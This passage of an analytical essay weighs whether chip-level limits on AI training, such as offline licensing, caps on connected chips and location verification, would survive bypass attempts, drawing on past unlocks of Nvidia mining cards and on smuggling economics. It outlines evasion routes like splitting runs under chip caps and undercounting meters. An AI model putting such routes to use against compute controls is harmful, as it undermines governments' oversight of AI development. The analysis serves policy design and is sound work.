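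A legal penalty deters people only if they think they might be caught, and a car's records can help catch them. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, the suspects had traded tips on how to conceal the logs that showed they had activated FSD.

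## Whether the commercial record carries over to limits on AI training

Hobbyists, small software teams and a few academics broke most of the commercial locks, usually to save or earn modest sums. A limit on AI training would face governments and companies with enormous budgets. A regulator might also enforce it with inspectors and criminal penalties, which Nvidia never had against miners. Such a limit could therefore be either easier or harder to bypass than the commercial locks were.

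### What the proposals ask of a chip

Under the most detailed proposal, Petrie's offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has clock cycles left on a licence from a regulator. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days at the A100's top clock speed of 1.41 GHz. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon be useless, and a regulator could halt a dangerous project by issuing no more licences.

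The design needs three hardware features. The chip must verify the signature on its firmware, so the owner can't load a version without the limit. It needs rollback protection, so the owner can't return to a version that predates the limit. And it needs permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, to hold the chip's identity and a record of the licences it has used. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100, the data-centre chip that followed the A100, has all three, though the documents don't specify how much of that memory is free. If so, a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in data centres. The proposal gives a rough estimate of three months for a demonstration and six for a sturdier version. Building the mechanism into new hardware would take two to four years.

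O'Gara and colleagues describe licensing more generally, as a combination of licences, a meter that records what the chip does, and some way to slow or stop the chip. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic or energy instead of clock cycles, and a chip that counted several of these could detect tampering with one of the counts. They cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system that a company has already deployed. It shows how a chip can check a licence, but it provides little evidence of how well the check resists attack, because few people had much reason to attack it.

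Scher and Thiergart imagine firmware that would block a training job spread across more than 16 processors. This is harder than offline licensing, which only requires a chip to count its own cycles, because the firmware must determine how many other chips are working on the same job and whether the job is training at all. It is therefore a workload restriction, and could fail in the same two ways as Nvidia's mining limiter, by missing a disguised job or blocking a permitted one.

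These designs also have weaknesses in any caps on bandwidth between chips, in licence renewal, and in the signing keys, which someone could steal.

### When a bypass pays

A simple model helps to compare a mining card with an AI chip. Suppose an attacker can unlock n chips and gains g from each. Finding the bypass costs F, applying it costs c per chip, and P is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught times the cost of getting caught. The bypass pays when

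n × g > F + n × c + P

For example, c and P were close to zero for the software unlock of the CMP 170HX. The gain per card is uncertain. Digital Citizen reported that cards which had recently sold for roughly $100 to $200 were being offered for more than $1,000. But sellers don't always get what they ask, and some cards unlock less memory than others, so $550 is a more cautious estimate of the gain. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* gives sales estimates of about 12,000 to 37,000 cards, so at $550 each the unlock was worth roughly $7 million to $20 million in total.

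If five engineers at $300,000 a year had needed a full year to find the unlock, they would have cost $1.5 million. The unlock would have been worth at least four times that.

However, no single person could collect that money, because whoever found the unlock would have had to buy thousands of cards without anyone noticing. An owner with ten cards gained about $5,500, enough to pay one of those engineers for a week. This probably helps explain why the lock lasted as long as it did. A company with 12,000 AI chips in its own data centre would keep the whole gain, so it could justify hiring the team.

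The profit is smaller if each chip needs physical work. The equipment for Kate's attack on the same card costs about $10, as Leong reports, but the work takes between one and 48 hours. Tom's Hardware put the price of a locked card at $250. If each card takes eight hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour, and one card in ten is ruined, the average cost is $400 for labour plus $25 for ruined cards. The average gain is 0.9 × $550, or $495. That leaves $70 per card, or $0.8 million to $2.6 million in total, which might not cover the cost of the engineers.

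If each card needs ten hours, the attacker loses $30 per card, so owning more cards increases the loss. A large enough number of chips can always repay the cost of finding a bypass, but not a cost per chip that exceeds the gain from each one. Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of these mechanisms, draws a similar distinction. A programming error that exists in every chip gives the attacker a cheap and general bypass, whereas the cost rises with every chip if the attacker has to use special equipment to extract a different secret from each.

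In one respect, the labour figures overstate the attacker's work, because much of the time is spent on automatic retries and one technician could look after several cards at once.

The gain from a bypass is so much larger for AI chips that costs of this size hardly matter. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. Such a server normally holds eight processors, so at the top price a Chinese buyer pays $425,000 for each, at least $340,000 more than an American buyer would. If every B300 needed a licence that a smuggled one couldn't get, a bypass could be worth about $340,000 per chip to the smuggler, around 600 times the gain on a mining card.

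With a fivefold markup, the smuggler could ruin four of every five chips and still recover the cost of all five. That markup is based on the highest asking prices, and part of it compensates for the risk of smuggling, so the true gain is certainly lower. But even a tenth of the markup, $34,000, would pay for hundreds of hours of skilled work on each chip. A physical obstacle that would deter the owner of a mining card is therefore far from enough to deter a smuggler.

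### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist can argue that because the commercial limits mostly failed, a limit on AI training should be expected to fail too. On this view, people who want to evade the limit have at least as much to gain as miners and hobbyists had. The limit would depend on the same kind of enforcement, and attackers would again have physical access to the chip. A few successes would also be enough to defeat the limit's purpose.

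I think most people who work on these mechanisms would accept some version of this, but each premise faces a serious objection.

#### The incentives are at least as strong

The black-market prices support this premise if we look only at the gain. AI differs most from mining in the penalties. Nvidia did not know which people buying gaming cards in shops would mine with them. But O'Gara and colleagues note that only a handful of organisations develop frontier AI, and that they typically use many advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A regulator could realistically track who bought them.

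These buyers also have a lot to lose. Suppose a bypass would be worth $500 million to a company. If the company has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty of more than $5 billion should deter it, and if it has a 50 percent chance, $1 billion is enough. Those are huge fines, but a company that had to stop using its chips and could not buy the next generation might well lose that much without any fine. Cloud companies have a similar but weaker reason to pay for their vGPU licences.

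A list of buyers records only who bought the chips first. Ferreira's report describes finding a banned chip in Shenzhen as a matter of asking the right person, and GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes meeting the middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. An additional criminal charge for altering firmware will do little to deter someone who already trades in smuggled servers, and a government that sponsors a bypass will not prosecute itself.

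So expected penalties are high for companies that would probably have obeyed anyway, and low for many of the buyers the limit is meant to stop. The objection still has some force, because licensing could expose smuggling that nobody notices today. An inspector who found chips missing could tell the regulator to stop issuing licences for them. The smuggler would then need a working bypass, whereas smuggled chips now work without one.

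#### The enforcement is of the same kind

Offline licensing depends on signed firmware. So did the memory lock on the CMP 170HX, and a flaw in code that Nvidia had signed was enough to undo it. Newer server chips may have better security, however. According to the product document that Petrie quotes, a separate device on the H100 checks the firmware before the processor can start, and it supports rollback protection and the cancelling of old keys.

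Licensing could also solve the problem of owners refusing updates, which recurs throughout the commercial cases. Miners stayed on old drivers and owners of Alder Lake processors avoided new microcode, and Nvidia and Intel could do little about it. In a method called attestation, a chip signs a report about itself, which could include the oldest firmware version it will still accept. A regulator could require this report before issuing the next licence. If an owner declined to install a correction, the chip would then stop working within days or weeks.

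This is the best technical reason to expect an AI limit to last longer than the commercial ones. But once an attacker has bypassed the licence check, the chip no longer needs new licences, so the regulator can't use them to force an update.

It is also unclear how well the better security would enforce limits on AI training. O'Gara and colleagues note that the existing components were designed for other threats. Much of the past work on chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker. They want researchers to retest the components with that in mind. The label "data-centre chip" does not guarantee good security either, since the CMP 170HX contained the same chip as the A100.

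Rohlf expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for errors, and to target the source code and the engineers who wrote it. Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen Nvidia's firmware source code in 2022, apparently with far fewer resources than a state has. Rohlf concludes that the implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. He acknowledges a counterexample, the iPhone's Secure Enclave (a separate processor that protects the phone's sensitive data), which has largely withstood attack in recent years. But he thinks an adversary would invest far more in evading export controls than anyone has invested in breaking into an iPhone.

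#### The attacker holds the hardware

Physical possession of the hardware was enough for the students who attacked the Tesla, for Gaasedelen with the Xbox One and for Kate with the mining card. They could work in private for as long as they liked. The owner of a licensed data centre might not have that freedom, because a regulator could inspect the site.

Petrie suggests unannounced visits, at which inspectors would look for signs of tampering and confirm that the chips are where they should be. Packaging that shows visible damage when opened would help, and it is easier to build than a sealed enclosure because it doesn't have to keep a skilled attacker out.

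Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner has altered 5 percent of the chips, checking 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. The sample size is nearly the same for a data centre with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. If the owner has altered only one chip in a thousand, though, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

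All of this assumes that the alteration leaves a mark, which a bypass in software might not, and that the inspectors can get in. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification from an earlier report, which separates attackers into those who spend little and are very afraid of discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, and those who spend a lot and don't care whether they are discovered. Inspection could work very well against owners who fear discovery, but a state that doesn't care can turn the inspectors away, and a smuggler won't tell them where the chips are.

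Chips need built-in protection against these attackers. Engineers could put each chip in an enclosure that deletes the chip's keys, or even destroys the chip, when sensors detect a break-in. But if each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. AI chips also produce a lot of heat, and the enclosure would have to release it without giving attackers a way in.

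Many people also have the skills to modify chips by hand. GamersNexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. O'Gara et al. mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming cards for use in AI data centres. Neither kind of work required defeating a security mechanism, so these cases are only weak evidence of how well such workshops would do against one. But they do show that needing a day of manual work per card doesn't prevent this kind of modification when good chips are scarce.

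#### A few successes are enough

A training cap meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of dangerous model has to meet a much higher standard than any commercial lock did, because it fails as soon as one developer gets around it. Nvidia, by contrast, would have been very pleased if its limiter had kept half of the miners from buying gaming cards.

A global ban needs a lock that no one can break, but a policy that aims for delay mostly does not. An export control can succeed by making a rival's progress slower and more expensive, and a lock that half of the smugglers can't break would help do that.

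Limits on AI training may be harder to bypass than the commercial record suggests, because even a single evader would need thousands of chips that all work together for weeks. Digital Citizen warned that some unlocked mining cards were stable only at lower memory capacities. A hobbyist with one unstable card can use less of its memory or sell it, but in a large training run, one failed chip can interrupt the others. If each of 10,000 chips normally fails once in five years, the run is interrupted about every four and a half hours. If altering the chips makes failures ten times as common, the run is interrupted every 26 minutes and may spend more time recovering than training.

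A software bypass would probably harm reliability less, because it doesn't touch the circuit board. The eight rented CMP cards in the July 2026 tests all passed their memory checks, and their speeds differed by less than 2.5 percent. Eight cards are far fewer than 10,000, but the tests showed no sign that unlocking itself makes a chip erratic.

A cap on the number of connected chips has another weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could split a training run between groups that each stay within the cap, and compromise only the devices needed to pass results between the groups. With a cap of 16 and one altered chip in each group, a developer with 100,000 chips would have to alter 6,250 of them. Compared with altering every chip, this would cut both the cost of the alterations and the number of chips that might become unreliable by a factor of 16.

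Splitting a run like this usually makes it slower, though researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Inspection would still be a threat, since checking 47 random chips would give a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, if the alteration was visible. Offline licensing is less exposed to this problem because every chip needs its own licence, including unaltered ones.

Whether the commercial record is a good guide depends mostly on whom a limit is supposed to stop. The pessimistic argument seems strong if the target is a state or a buyer of smuggled chips, and rather weak if it is a licensed company in a country that enforces its laws.

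### What a partial bypass would achieve

A partial bypass raised a miner's income in proportion to the speed it recovered. A card that ran at 70 percent of full speed earned 70 percent of the full income, and the miner could not make up the other 30 percent later.

A partial bypass of a speed limit weakens a training cap more than it weakened LHR, because an AI developer cares about the finished model and can make up for slow chips by training for longer. If a bypass restores the chips to 70 percent of full speed, a run that would have taken 90 days takes 129. The developer waits 39 more days and pays for more electricity, but gets the same model. A developer with spare chips could avoid the delay by using them too, as long as the bypass also worked on them.

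A partial bypass matters less if the cap limits how many chips can work together. Doubling a cap of 16 chips to 32 would be a large gain in percentage terms, but almost useless to a developer who wanted to use 100,000. One group of 32 chips has about 0.03 percent of that computing power, so a training run that takes 90 days on 100,000 chips would take more than 700 years.

The CMP 170HX illustrates a third possibility, in which a bypass restores some functions but another remains a bottleneck. After the software unlock, the card's slow link to the host computer would still hinder training. A designer who wanted a limit to keep working if part of it failed could therefore restrict several things that training needs, but many legitimate users need the same things.

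In offline licensing, the most likely partial failure is a meter that undercounts. If an attacker made the meter miss half of the chip's clock cycles, each licence would last twice as long. The owner would still depend on the regulator, so the regulator could still shut the chips down, though later. This is a much milder failure than a bypass that makes the chip ignore licences.

### How long a lock would need to hold

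A limit on AI training might not have to last very long. O'Gara's group puts the working life of an AI chip at about three years, and suggests that a new generation every two years would force attackers to start again, provided the vendor fixed the old flaws. The CMP 170HX's memory lock held for more than three years, so it would have been a success by this standard.

But that lifespan applies to companies that can buy better chips. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Buyers who can't get new chips keep the old ones running, so a flaw discovered in a chip's fifth year is still useful to the buyers export controls are meant to restrain.

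Whether old chips matter depends on what the limit is for. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continues, the largest runs in five years will use about a thousand times as much as today's. A regulator who only wants to control the leading models could then stop worrying about old chips. But one who thinks a model of a certain ability is dangerous, even when better ones exist, would have to worry about old chips more each year, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less computing power.

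### Whether vendors and governments want the limits to hold

When somebody unlocks a commercial product, the vendor may lose a sale. A chip maker that sells a chip with a training cap has already been paid, and unlocking the chip makes it, if anything, more useful to the customer. The chip maker therefore cares about the lock almost entirely because of what a government will do if the lock fails.

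Petrie proposes to change this by letting companies sell locked chips to customers who can't legally buy unlocked ones. The lock would then give the vendor access to a market it would want to keep. But to keep that market, the vendor would need a lock that satisfied the regulator, and such a lock might not work. To address this conflict, the proposal would have outsiders test the design and a regulator decide on licences, since a manufacturer might approve too many. It also suggests that manufacturers pay people who report flaws, or that governments relax export controls only if nobody finds a serious flaw. Nvidia had no comparable reason to invite attacks on its mining limiter.

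Vendors do have some motives of their own. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip that could report what it was doing would help a company enforce its own terms, such as Nvidia's ban on using gaming cards in data centres. But customers may refuse to buy a chip that a foreign government can stop. GamersNexus reports that China's internet regulator has labelled some American graphics processors a security risk and asked about government backdoors in them. Petrie argues that owners would prefer offline licensing, which gives nobody remote access to the chip, to a system that lets a regulator monitor and control it from a distance. A customer in Beijing, however, would care more that the chip stops when an American regulator declines to renew its licence.

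American legislators have focused on where chips are, which is a more modest goal than controlling what they run. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers and lobbyists may have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports on an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

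Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is one side's account. If it's accurate, it is consistent with Nvidia being able to build such a mechanism but preferring not to have to. It provides little evidence about limits on training, though, because a chip can report its location without being able to stop computing, and locating a chip doesn't require determining what it is computing.

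By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing new chip export controls, mainly a ban on sales, though none was law yet. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The most important, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act may be another, since Newsroom America listed it in November among three chip bills that might join the package.

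A complete ban would weaken the incentive that Petrie describes. If Nvidia can't sell a Blackwell chip in China with or without a lock, the Chinese market gives it no reason to develop a good lock. A law that allowed sales of chips with a proven lock would give it a reason, but would also supply chips to the buyers most likely to attack the lock. Given what happened with the CMP 170HX, I can see why a legislator would choose the ban.

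Meanwhile, companies keep installing chips that have no limit. Rohlf points out that an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power, so a lock on new chips does little while equally capable unlocked ones are available, including any that China makes. Miners did the same when they looked for RTX 3080s made before the limiter was added. Petrie hopes to bring existing chips under control with a firmware update, and would encourage owners to install it by making their warranty or their permission to buy more chips depend on it. That could persuade a company that plans to buy from Nvidia again, but the owner of a smuggled server has no warranty to lose.
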